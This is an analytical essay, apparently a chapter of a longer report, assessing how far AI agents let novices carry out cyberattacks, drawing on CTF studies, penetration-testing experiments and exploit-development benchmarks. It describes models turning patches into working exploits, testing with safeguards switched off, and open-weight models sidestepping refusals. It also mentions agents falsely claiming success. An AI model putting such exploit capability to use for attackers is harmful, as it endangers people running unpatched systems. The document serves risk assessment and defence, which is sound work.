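The inference is still fairly good for these challenges. In the trial, a novice had to understand the model's advice well enough to carry it out. In the retest, the agent planned the attack, wrote the code, ran it and corrected its own mistakes. The human only had to install the software, state the goal and restart things that got stuck, none of which requires knowing how to break into a computer. RAND concedes that some non-technical users may find installation daunting, but says this barrier is dropping quickly, partly because a chatbot can help.

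The researchers may also have helped in less visible ways. They knew each challenge had a solution, so it made sense to tell a failing agent to keep trying. On a real system, an agent may be failing because there is no way in, and a novice could waste days on a secure target or abandon a vulnerable one too early. Success is also easy to confirm in a CTF, because the agent either has the flag or doesn't. On a real network, a novice may have to trust the agent's claim that an exploit worked or that the stolen files are worth anything. People who study AI and hacking for a living may also word even a simple request more clearly than a beginner would, or recognise sooner that a process has hung. Finally, a retest by researchers cannot show how often an agent would refuse a novice's own requests.

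Experiments show that models can score quite differently alone than when people use them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that models working alone on computer-based biology tasks often did better than novices who had them as assistants. The novices hindered the models, or at least failed to make full use of them. If that happened with hacking agents, the retest would overstate what beginners can do. The problem should be smaller with agents because they give users fewer opportunities to interfere than chatbots do, but nobody has measured it on RAND's challenges.

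*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a difference in the opposite direction in penetration testing, in which people attack a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. The researchers matched 40 people into 20 pairs, mainly by their experience of such work, and randomly gave one member of each pair a coding agent running on a DeepSeek model. Each participant then spent eight hours on an identical copy of a test network, most of which they could not reach directly from outside. Those with the agent reported more genuine weaknesses on more machines, and more of them got results on the internal part of the network, though the highest individual score went to someone working without AI. The researchers also ran the agent alone, with the same model and time limit, and it did not gain a foothold on any internal machine.

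On that network, the agent's solo result would have been a poor guide to what a person could achieve with it, because people supplied something the agent lacked. The participants with AI intervened 1,131 times, or about seven times an hour each. RAND's researchers intervened far less and succeeded at everything they tried, but the two studies used different models and different kinds of task. RAND's challenges had a defined goal, while Yu and colleagues left testers to decide what was worth attacking and how far to pursue it. A single unsuccessful run with one model is also weak evidence about what agents in general can do alone. Still, it is a reason not to assume that an agent that needs no help with a set of challenges will need none on an unfamiliar network. Yu and colleagues' participants also had backgrounds too varied to represent novices, so the study doesn't show whether a beginner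 who intervened as often would have helped.

Nobody would need to tell beginners that agents can do this work, because entrants in live competitions already use them. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73% of AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge in one event, compared with 46% of human-only teams. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* describes agents turning up in a student competition in 2026.

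The other large difference between RAND's retest and a real attack is that the targets were not actively defended. No one noticed the intrusion, cut off the connection or changed a password partway through. Agents tend to act conspicuously and repeat failed steps until they work, which they can do freely against a passive target but which is likely to get them caught on a monitored network. Sperisen and colleagues say that evaluations now need active defenders, and that testing attacks alone leaves out how AI helps defenders. Such tests are expensive to build, and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

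But many real systems are nearly as passive as a CTF. Small organisations run old software with known flaws and have nobody watching it. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". An agent can now write and run the attack code that a script kiddie used to get from someone more skilled. For systems like these, the retest is good evidence that the attacker no longer has to supply the expertise. It is much weaker evidence of this for companies that install updates and employ people to respond to alarms.

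A small experiment would settle the narrower question of whether novices can get the same results from these agents on the same challenges. Trials like RAND's need hundreds of people because they are designed to detect modest effects. If agents really take novices from almost no completions to almost all, ten people would be enough to show an effect, with five using an agent and five working without one. If all five in the first group completed a hard chain and none in the second did, the result would be statistically significant, since chance alone would produce that split less than 1% of the time. Five successes out of five would still be consistent with a true success rate as low as about 55%, so measuring how reliably novices succeed would take a larger group. Even 55% would be remarkable, because nearly everyone RAND recruited had failed these challenges a few months earlier.

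## How much skill in directing the AI still matters

Two people can give the same agent the same target and get different results. One may describe the task better, notice sooner that the agent is stuck, or recognise when it falsely reports success. If these skills make a large difference and mainly experts have them, a capable agent alone would not make a novice an effective attacker.

### A competition where people were the bottleneck

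In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), from IBM and the American university William & Mary, watched people use AI during a live 24-hour CTF. Its 17 challenges were new, so their solutions were unlikely to be in any AI model's training data. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study. Most were undergraduates, and 17 had never entered a CTF. They used a chat assistant that ran several of Anthropic's models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers analysed the 2,299 messages it recorded.

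Before the event, participants reported how much they knew about security and how many security challenges they had solved with AI. Among those with little security knowledge, 91% of people with plenty of AI experience completed several challenges, while 85% of people with little AI experience completed one or none. The groups were small, and the figures don't isolate skill with AI, because anyone who has solved many challenges with it has also had some practice at hacking. The highest scorers generally reported expertise in both security and using AI.

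The messages show that experienced AI users broke problems into steps more often than people with little AI experience. They also succeeded at 62% of the tasks they brought to the assistant, compared with 27% for the less experienced users, who ran into more AI errors. The less experienced users' conversations contained 91% of the cases in which a model's safeguards interfered, which supports the suspicion from RAND's trial that refusals hinder novices the most.

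Participants at every level did a poor job of checking the assistant's suggestions. Most had said they preferred to understand a command before running it, but during the competition they typically ran what the assistant suggested and sent back the output within 23 seconds. They rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the conversations and thought these users were doing little more than passing commands and output between the AI and the computer.

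This reviewer found that on hard challenges, people with little security knowledge gave the assistant too little information at the start and then kept refining an approach that could not work. Stronger teams told the assistant what they had noticed, for example that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose. Some of the weakest teams pasted in the whole challenge again and again. This worked 13% of the time, about half the usual success rate for novices, but people probably did this mostly on challenges they had already failed to solve.

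Tang and colleagues also gave the challenges to four autonomous agents, each run with three of the models that the competitors could use. The best agent solved 12 of the 17 challenges and scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have put it second overall. It ran for about four hours and cost about US$96. It used Sonnet 4.5, which was also available to the human teams, nearly all of which scored lower.

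The agents had some advantages. They could attempt each challenge up to three times, with a larger budget each time, and they ran commands directly, while the competitors often had to copy commands and results back and forth. The harness also mattered, since the worst of the four agents solved only three challenges with Sonnet 4.5. But users don't have to build a good harness themselves. Claude Code, which anyone can install, solved 11 and would have finished third.

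### What follows if the person is the bottleneck

Suppose a model solves 70% of challenges when it gets a clear task and the right information, and none otherwise. A novice provides both 40% of the time, and an expert 90% of the time.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Current model, directed by the user | 28% | 63% |
| Perfect model, directed by the user | 40% | 90% |
| Current model, finding the information itself | 70% | 70% |

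In this example, an agent that can gather information itself would help the novice more than a perfect model would, even though the agent is no more capable than the current model. The agent raises the novice's success rate from 28% to 70% without the novice learning anything, but raises the expert's by only seven points. A study of novices using chatbots could therefore become outdated even if the models stayed the same, because a better harness can remove the step where the novices failed.

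The example leaves out what an expert can add that the agent cannot find for itself. Tang and colleagues asked the developers of the best agent to help it with the five challenges it had failed. With a few hints it solved two more, which raised its score to 5,700, enough for first place. In one of these challenges, the agent had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a screen, which its computer did not have. A person with experience of reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) told it to study the code instead. The same person supplied a file that a firewall had blocked and later suggested looking at more of the code.

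A novice could probably have supplied the file if the agent had asked for it. Recognising that the agent should stop trying to run the program takes more understanding, though a novice might have noticed that it was getting nowhere. The developers knew their agent well and knew which challenges it had failed. No novices tried to help it, so the exercise shows that a little expert help can be valuable, but not whether a novice could have given the same help.

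### Leaving the agent alone or stepping in

*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of dividing work between students and AI in an international student competition. Teams had ten days for 16 challenges and could choose how to use AI. The 17 teams that directed a model themselves solved an average of 2.7 challenges. The two teams that built agents and left them to work alone averaged 5.5, and the three that combined both methods averaged 7.7.

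These averages are weak evidence of cause and effect. Teams with better engineers were probably more likely to build agents, and Xi and colleagues warn against crediting autonomy alone. Only five teams used agents. The averages also exclude teams that solved nothing.

The conversations resemble those in Tang and colleagues' study. In 29 of the 48 that Xi and colleagues examined, the person left the reasoning to the model and mostly asked for solutions or next steps. These conversations averaged fewer than two exchanges. Building an agent did not require an expert either. In a separate track for beginners, all 18 teams submitted one after five weeks of supported work, and 17 used the same simple design.

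People seemed most useful in reverse engineering. The teams that combined methods solved 44% of those challenges, the teams directing a model solved 12%, and the autonomous agents solved none. But the agents had only six chances, since there were two agent teams and three challenges.

Penetration testing resembles a real attack more closely, because nobody tells the tester where the weaknesses are. In a November 2026 study by Yu and colleagues, 13 of the 20 people with an agent found weaknesses on the internal part of the network, compared with three of 20 without one. The agent working alone never got that far, but it did well on the part it could reach. It scored 76 under a system that gave more points for more serious weaknesses, while the people using the same agent averaged 66. It was better than the typical participant at finding weaknesses, but worse at choosing the ones that led further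 into the network.

People who intervened more often tended to score higher. The correlation was 0.70, where 1 would mean that ranking people by interventions and by score gave the same order. This doesn't prove that the interventions raised the scores, because someone who is making progress has more decisions to make. One participant also did well with few interventions, scoring 126 with 27, while another scored 135 with 83.

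Some useful interventions required little expertise. When the agent told one participant that it had run out of options, the participant asked it to search more widely, and the agent then reached the internal network. Another participant accepted a similar report and stopped. A novice who persisted might have done better than the second participant. Other interventions drew on experience, as when someone noticed that an exploit was taking longer than it should and asked the agent to find out why. Yu and colleagues did not report results by skill level, and all their participants had practical penetration testing experience, so a novice might not have helped as much.

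The same researchers surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, and 85% said they would keep a person involved even if AI could do all the technical work. Their most common reason was to control risk and keep the agent within safe limits, which matters much less to a criminal. The next most common was to check results. Checking was needed in the experiment, where expert reviewers rejected about a quarter of the findings claimed in the AI-assisted participants' reports. False findings can ruin a professional report, but an attacker can tolerate more of them because one weakness that works may be enough. They still waste the attacker's time and may cause a novice to give up.

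### Do stronger users gain more?

Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 AI-assisted teams with 958 human-only teams in a three-day competition in November 2025. As mentioned earlier, a larger share of the AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge. The company ranked the teams in each group by their results and compared the groups at different levels of the rankings.

| Teams compared | Solve rate with AI, relative to human-only teams | Speed with AI, relative to human-only teams |
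|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times as high | 1.4 times as fast |
| Top 10% of each group | 2.3 times as high | 2.9 times as fast |
| Top 5% of each group | 1.69 times as high | 4.1 times as fast |

Among stronger teams, the AI-assisted group had a smaller lead in challenges solved and a larger lead in speed. Hack The Box concludes that AI mainly makes elite teams faster, while it helps weaker teams solve more challenges than they could alone, though they don't understand the work well enough to check it. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), lower-performing teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable teams without it, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops.

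Nobody assigned teams to the two groups at random, so the teams that brought agents may already have been more skilled or motivated. Hack The Box also sells security training, and it urges companies in its paper to train their staff and keep their experts. That is a reason to be careful with the company's interpretation of the figures, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

Ranking teams by their results also makes skill hard to judge, because a low-ranked team may consist of beginners or of experts whose agent kept breaking down. The slow pace of the worst-performing AI-assisted teams therefore does not show that AI slows beginners down. Among the top teams, the AI-assisted group's lead in solving challenges may shrink because there is less room for one. If strong human-only teams already solve 60% of the challenges, no group can solve more than 1.67 times as many. The top 5% of the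 AI-assisted group was also only six teams. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI-assisted team solved 32, so AI was not necessary for reaching the top.

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), a controlled experiment, gives better evidence about who gains most from AI help. In it, 24 novices and 24 experts each attempted two reverse-engineering challenges, with AI help on one chosen at random. AI roughly doubled the rate at which novices understood the programs, bringing it up to the experts' level. The experts gained very little, and the AI's false claims about vulnerabilities sometimes misled them.

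AI almost closed the gap between novices and experts in understanding a program, which shows that experts don't always gain the most from it. This result is more favourable to novices than Hack The Box's account, and it agrees with the skill-levelling that RAND suspected. But the novices were not complete beginners, because the researchers looked for people who had already used language models for reverse engineering, including students who had taken relevant courses. Understanding a program is also only one part of finishing an attack.

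### What ordinary software work can tell us

The largest dataset on this question comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), and it is unrelated to hacking. The paper analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript, rated how much the user seemed to know about the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert, and judged whether the user got what they wanted. "Verified" success also required hard evidence, such as the software passing its tests.

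| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

When a session ran into trouble, novices were also more likely to give up, abandoning it without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Most of the benefit of expertise came from getting past the novice level, and experts did only slightly better than intermediate users. Understanding the problem mattered more than being able to write the code. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, only slightly more than the 26% or so for people in other jobs.

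The way Anthropic measured expertise may exaggerate its effect. Expertise ratings depended partly on what users asked Claude to check, and verified success depended partly on the results of checks, so someone who asked for tests would tend to look more expert and leave more evidence of success. A novice may have ended up with a working program but no evidence that it worked. But novices were also 14 or 15 percentage points behind on partial success, which doesn't require such evidence, so the way expertise was measured probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

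These figures apply only loosely to hacking. In ordinary software work, much of the difficulty lies in knowing what the program should do. Anthropic describes an accountant who has never used the programming language Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce. An attacker's goal is often easier to state, and it is usually obvious when the agent has got into a machine, so a lack of expertise may be less of a handicap. On the other hand, attackers face active defenses and refusals from the AI, which people writing ordinary software seldom do. They also have to deal with systems they did not build and often can't inspect.

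Of the findings in Anthropic's data, the abandonment rates probably apply best to cyberattacks, because a beginner can get stuck at many points in an attack. But the novices in that data were doing whatever they needed that day, and some may have had little reason to continue. A person who expects a ransom may be more persistent. And if the agent can recover from its own errors, the user faces fewer decisions about whether to continue.

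### A gap can remain after both can do the damage

These studies seem to disagree about how much expertise matters, but a steady difference in skill can look large or small depending on the difficulty of the task. A simple formula from educational testing, the Rasch model, shows how:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − d))

Here P is the chance of success, s is the skill of the person and AI together, d is the difficulty of the task, and e is about 2.718. When s equals d, they succeed half the time. Suppose a novice with today's AI has a skill of 2, an expert with the same AI has a skill of 4, and a better AI adds 3 to both.

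| Target | Novice, today's AI | Expert, today's AI | Novice, better AI | Expert, better AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (d = 0) | 88% | 98% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Medium (d = 3) | 27% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| Hard (d = 6) | 2% | 12% | 27% | 73% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. With today's AI, researchers would rightly conclude that expertise hardly matters if they tested people on easy targets, and that it matters a great deal if they used medium ones. The better AI raises the novice's chance against a medium target from 27% to 88%, even though the expert is still two points more skilled. If breaking into medium targets is enough to cause serious harm, the expert's remaining advantage does little to protect victims.

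AI may not help everyone equally, although the formula assumes it does. In Basque and colleagues' experiment, it helped novices more, which would shrink the gap between them and experts. The gap could grow if experts learn to run many agents at once. The more direct test is whether novices with AI can outperform experts without it, but most of these studies did not make that comparison.

CyLab Academy, which runs the student competition picoCTF, reports that the 50 best teams of 2026 all solved every challenge and tied on points, so only speed separated them. In 2025, first and fiftieth place were 1,500 points apart. Nearly half of the active first-time entrants in 2026 solved at least one hard challenge, compared with 20–26% in 2021, 2023 and 2024. The organisers think AI is the most plausible explanation, although they could not see which tools entrants used. The best teams may still have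 differed greatly in ability, but the challenges were no longer hard enough to measure the difference.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) illustrates the gap that can remain between a novice using AI and an expert. The case study followed one student with about six years of IT experience but none in hacking. Using an agent with models from 2024 and early 2025, the student attempted five challenges from an Austrian national competition and solved four, including one rated hard. The student had still not solved the fifth, a medium-difficulty cryptography puzzle, after 20 attempts and ten hours. The one expert who reported solving it needed a single attempt.

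The student was one of the paper's two authors and had six years of technical work behind them, unlike most beginners. The study also didn't test what the student could have done without AI, so it can't measure uplift. Its results do suggest that a less skilled user may get through by making more attempts. On every challenge, the student needed more attempts than the average competitor who answered the researchers' survey. One challenge took 19 attempts and seven hours, compared with averages of about four attempts and just under two hours. Someone developing an exploit in private can fail that many times without being detected, but an intruder on a monitored network probably can't.

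## Turning a known flaw into a working exploit

Exploit development is finishing work in the strictest sense, because someone has already found the flaw and the remaining task is to use it to give an attacker control. In early 2026, AI models almost never managed this on well-protected software, but by that autumn the best ones often did.

### From a crash to control

Many serious flaws let an outsider's input make a program read or write memory it shouldn't. Crashing a program this way can be fairly easy, because almost any wrong write will do. Lee and Brumley (2026) point out in *ExploitBench* that even a fuzzer, a tool that sends a program many semi-random inputs, can trigger a flaw.

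To gain control, an attacker has to make the program run their instructions without crashing first. Modern software makes this harder by randomizing where code and data sit in memory and by isolating the parts that handle untrusted data. An exploit therefore usually works in stages, each giving the attacker a little more control to use in the next. An exploit that works on one version of the software may fail on another.

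The kernel, the core of an operating system, is an especially hard target. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) explains that other programs keep changing the kernel's memory, that many of its flaws depend on timing the attacker can't fully control, and that a crash leaves few clues about what went wrong. Few people were good at this work, and it took them a long time.

Other exploits are much simpler. Lee and Brumley note that exploiting a flaw in a web application is essentially a single step. Researchers have mostly tested AI on browsers and operating systems, which are among the hardest targets.

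### The race after a patch

Exploit developers often start from a patch, the update that fixes a flaw, because comparing the software before and after the update shows roughly where the flaw was. Security researchers call a flaw with a public fix an N-day, as opposed to a zero-day, which has no fix yet. Attackers use N-days against people who haven't installed the update.

The difficulty of writing the exploit used to give defenders time. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 N-days took attackers a month or more to exploit. They also cite the WannaCry ransomware, which struck 59 days after Microsoft released the fix. WannaCry is a poor example because the 59 days don't show how long its exploit took to write. Its makers reused one that was older than the fix and is widely attributed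 to the US National Security Agency.

### Anthropic's test on patched flaws

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much of this work the company's models could do alone. They used 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript and 21 for the Windows kernel. Each model had three tries at each flaw. A proof of concept had to crash the unpatched software. For Firefox, a working exploit had to read a file that should have been out of reach. For Windows, it had to give an ordinary account full control of the machine.

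| Result | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: proofs of concept, out of 18 | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox: working exploits | 2 | 8 |
| Windows: proofs of concept, out of 21 | 15 | 18 |
| Windows: working exploits | 0 | 8 |

Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 were similarly good at triggering flaws, but Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting them. It turned 57% of its Firefox proofs of concept into working exploits, compared with 18% for Opus 4.8. On Windows, Opus 4.8 built several pieces of an exploit but could not combine them. A test that only checked whether the models could cause a crash would have missed most of the difference.

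Earlier models did worse still. On Firefox, Opus 4.5 produced two proofs of concept and no exploits, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each produced one exploit. On Windows, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each triggered 13 of the 21 flaws but exploited none.

Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox proof of concept in about 12 minutes, its first working exploit in just under an hour, and all eight exploits in roughly 12 hours. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes the source code of its fixes before users get the update, so an attacker with this model could have had the first exploit 18 days before the release. On Windows, the slowest exploit took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Even Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of an organisation's devices.

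The 18 Windows proofs of concept cost about $2,200, or roughly $120 each, and the eight exploits cost $15,700, or nearly $2,000 each. Getting from a crash to control was still the more expensive step, since each exploit cost about 16 times as much as a proof of concept, but $2,000 is far less than several weeks of a specialist's time would cost.

Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 13 of those. It also produced a full exploit for a flaw with the lowest rating. That exploit is a better reason to revise the ratings than the proofs of concept are, because a crash doesn't show that an attacker could gain control.

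Neither test covered a complete break-in. Xiao and colleagues ran Firefox's JavaScript engine by itself, without the further barrier that a browser normally puts between the engine and the rest of the computer. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine. An attacker would first need something like the Firefox exploit to get in, and then an exploit of the Windows kind.

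### Two academic benchmarks

University researchers published two larger tests in May 2026. Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench contains 41 flaws in V8, the equivalent engine in Google's Chrome and many other programs. They left V8's normal protections on and gave nine models the patch for each flaw. Each model had three runs per flaw, with up to 300 turns per run. A turn is one round of thinking plus one action. They recorded how far each model got.

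| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside a walled-off area | Reached beyond that area | Ran the attacker's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 (open-weight) | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

None of the eight publicly available models completed an exploit in this main test. They got stuck with widely varying amounts of their budget left, so a lack of time doesn't seem to be why they failed. GPT-5.5 did complete one when it ran inside OpenAI's own coding tool. Mythos Preview completed 18, and in one case it carried out a plan that two experts, Lee and the person who wrote an earlier exploit for the same flaw, had discussed and dismissed as too complex.

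Mythos Preview's runs cost $204 on average. Three runs at each of the 41 flaws would therefore cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each flaw the model exploited. That estimate is close to Xiao and colleagues' figure for Windows, although the targets were quite different. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws.

Wang and colleagues' ExploitGym is broader, with 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The researchers gave the models an input that already triggered the flaw, so the test measured only whether they could turn it into a working exploit. Each model had one attempt of up to two hours, with standard protections switched off. The researchers then switched the protections on and repeated the successful attempts.

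| Model | Working exploits, protections off | Still successful with protections on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

Standard protections stopped more than two thirds of Mythos Preview's exploits and all of those from the four weakest models. But the table understates what the models could do in one respect, because the benchmark did not count break-ins that used a different flaw from the one the researchers had assigned. Mythos Preview made 69 of these break-ins and GPT-5.5 made 90, and they would be just as useful to an attacker.

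The researchers tested two models with a six-hour limit. Mythos Preview, the stronger model, was still finding new exploits after two hours, while Opus 4.6 found nearly all of its exploits in the first half hour. More time would therefore not have made up for the weaker model's lack of ability.

With protections on, Mythos Preview exploited 44% of the V8 flaws in Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench but only 9% of those in Wang and colleagues' ExploitGym. ExploitBench took its flaws from a public tracker of V8 exploits, provided the patch, and allowed three runs. ExploitGym withheld the patch, allowed one attempt, and included flaws that may be impossible to exploit. Neither percentage is a good estimate of the chance that an attacker could exploit the next flaw a company announces.

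Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, concludes that the final version of Mythos Preview is much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. Some people had thought the excitement about Mythos Preview was overblown because the two models scored about the same on older tests. Epoch AI found that the scores were similar because both models were near the maximum on many of those tests, and because some early assessments used a weaker version of Mythos Preview. ExploitGym supports Epoch AI's conclusion overall but not for every kind of target, since GPT-5.5 exploited 22 kernel flaws and Mythos Preview exploited 12.

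### Scores by September 2026

The May results were out of date by September, when OpenAI published these scores in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of a new flagship model.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 30.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% |

Mythos Preview's 157 exploits in May amounted to 17.5% of ExploitGym. The comparison is not exact because OpenAI tested its two models without a time limit, though it says they worked so fast that this made little difference. Opus 5's result is perhaps the most informative. Anthropic describes the model as general-purpose, with no specific training for hacking, and found it substantially worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws, but it still scored higher on ExploitGym than Mythos Preview had.

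A perfect score on ExploitBench may partly reflect memory, because its flaws are public and may have appeared in the models' training data. OpenAI therefore built a similar test from 20 serious V8 flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39%. Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits on its work. The scores may also have dropped partly because the new flaws are harder, and OpenAI says some may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions. But Astra's score fell by a factor of about two and a half, while Sol's fell by a factor of nearly seven even with the looser limits, so much of the difference between the two models had not shown up on ExploitBench. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test.

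### The expertise in the harness

Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person could now write exploits for a month's patches in an afternoon, "for a few thousand dollars and with no specialized expertise". Two weeks earlier, five of the same researchers had been more cautious. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that writing exploits would take "dramatically less specialist expertise" once models like Mythos Preview became widely available, which they expected within six to twelve months.

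Turning patches into exploits in an afternoon is plausible if many attempts run in parallel. But it is an exaggeration to say this would work for a month's worth of patches, because Mythos Preview produced exploits for only eight of the 21 Windows flaws, which came from two months of updates.

No novices took part, so the statement about expertise is an inference from how little human help the model received while it was working. Anthropic's specialists helped beforehand by choosing the patches, preparing the test machines, running some of the software analysis and building the system that checked whether an exploit worked. They also told the model that each Firefox patch fixed a security flaw and how severe the flaw was. An attacker watching Mozilla's code before a release would have to pick the security fixes out from all the other changes. The 18-day head start depends on this step, which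 Anthropic did not test.

ExploitBench's grading software also helped the models by reporting which stages each attempt had passed. Real attackers can test whether an exploit works on their own copy of the software, but they get no reliable report of how far a partly working exploit got. Experts are good at judging whether such a partial result is worth pursuing.

But the weaker models had all this help too. Opus 4.8 used the same harness as Mythos Preview on Windows and produced no exploits, so the specialists' contribution to the harness was not enough to produce one. The knowledge that made the difference must have come from the model. Lee and Brumley's results also support this. When they added automatic prompts urging models to keep going or wrap up, the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the walled-off area rose from 13 to 22, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from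 16 to eight. Neither completed an exploit, and the number Mythos Preview completed fell from 18 to 16.

This shows that the harness wasn't sufficient, but it may still have been necessary. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether Mythos Preview could have done the preparation itself, or how well it would have performed without that preparation. ExploitGym comes closer to what an ordinary user would have, because Wang and colleagues ran each model in its own developer's standard coding tools. But they report giving Mythos Preview an extra file of instructions, although Cheng and colleagues describe the prompts as identical for all models.

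If the harness does contain necessary expertise, that protects victims only while harnesses are hard to get. Once someone has built one, anybody can use it, much as script kiddies used tools that others had written. Lee and Brumley have published theirs so that other researchers can repeat the tests. Much of the preparation looks more like general system administration than exploit writing, and coding agents are already good at system administration. A technically competent person without exploit-writing skills could therefore plausibly reproduce these results with the same model. The evidence that a complete beginner could do so is thinner and comes mostly from RAND's retest, in which agents solved easier problems with almost no guidance.

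Money can replace some of an expert's judgement. In ExploitGym, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after concluding that a flaw was impossible to exploit. An experienced developer might know when the model is wrong, but a novice with enough money can try the next patch instead. At Mythos Preview's success rate on Windows, someone who picked patches at random would try an average of 2.6 per working exploit.

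Anthropic's study and ExploitGym both measured models with their safeguards off. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's standard filters back on for GPT-5.5, the model produced no exploits, and in 88% of cases the filters blocked it before it took any action. They used ordinary prompts and did not try to get around the filters, so the result doesn't show how well the filters would stop a determined attacker. The public version of Astra also refuses to develop proof-of-concept exploits. A novice with an ordinary subscription would not have had the help that Xiao and colleagues measured, even though the underlying model could provide it.

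### Tests by outsiders, and targets that still hold

Open-weight models make that last barrier much weaker. In May, GLM-5.1 exploited four of ExploitGym's 898 flaws and none of ExploitBench's 41. Its successor, GLM 5.3, did far better in a test that Epoch AI published later in 2026. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that the model could turn Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits needed only a single click from the victim.

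This is the best outside support for Anthropic's claim, because it comes from a different organisation using a model that anyone can download. It confirms that exploits have become cheap to produce and that attackers don't need access to a restricted model. It doesn't show whether someone without expertise could do the same, because a researcher ran this test too.

In November, Anyday Security tried GLM-5.3 on hundreds of patched flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and Linux. The company reports in *“No Public PoC” Is Dead* (2026) that the model "exploited" more than 200 of them, at a median cost of $25.42. But it counted anything from a reproducible crash upwards, so many of the 200 may be proofs of concept rather than working exploits. That could explain why its cost is so far below Epoch AI's. Anyday also ran the model with its own software and sells related services. Its more useful finding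 is that 80% of the working exploits had no public equivalent, so the model probably wasn't copying them.

An earlier experiment suggested that computing power might replace human skill. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.2 shows how AI can generate real-world cyber exploits* reports that it produced more than 40 working exploits, most of which took under an hour and cost about $30 per attempt. Yet a few months later, the newer GPT-5.5 completed none in ExploitBench's main test, which used harder targets, so a model can produce cheap exploits for easier targets long before it can break harder ones.

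Irregular, an outside security company, found a similar limit for Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones, meaning systems with strong protections throughout. OpenAI's own experts got further. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model used previously unknown flaws to take over a computer when a hardened browser opened a file, and separately gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account.

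The two findings may be compatible, because each company chose its own targets and may mean something different by "hardened". OpenAI also qualifies its conclusion by saying that Astra can do this across many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". It says no person has to guide each step, but someone still has to supply the tools and access, and OpenAI's experts knew how to do that. Neither company tested whether a beginner could do the same.

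An exploit that works in the laboratory may also fail on a victim's machine. Lee and Brumley did not test whether the exploits would work when the attacker is unsure which version the victim runs, or whether they would get past security software. Cheng and colleagues note that an attacker may get only one attempt, so reliability matters a great deal. They report that Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time for a flaw whose public exploits worked only some of the time. The attacker would still have to find vulnerable machines and deliver the exploit to them without being noticed, which Xiao and colleagues acknowledge takes time and resources.

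## Carrying an intrusion through a whole network

A working exploit usually gives an attacker control of one machine. Reaching the data or equipment they want takes many more steps, and each depends on the results of earlier ones. In 2024 the NCSC expected this work to keep relying on human expertise. By December 2026, AI agents had taken over several simulated company networks without human help, including one whose designers had not deliberately built in an attack path.

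### What a range tests that a puzzle doesn't

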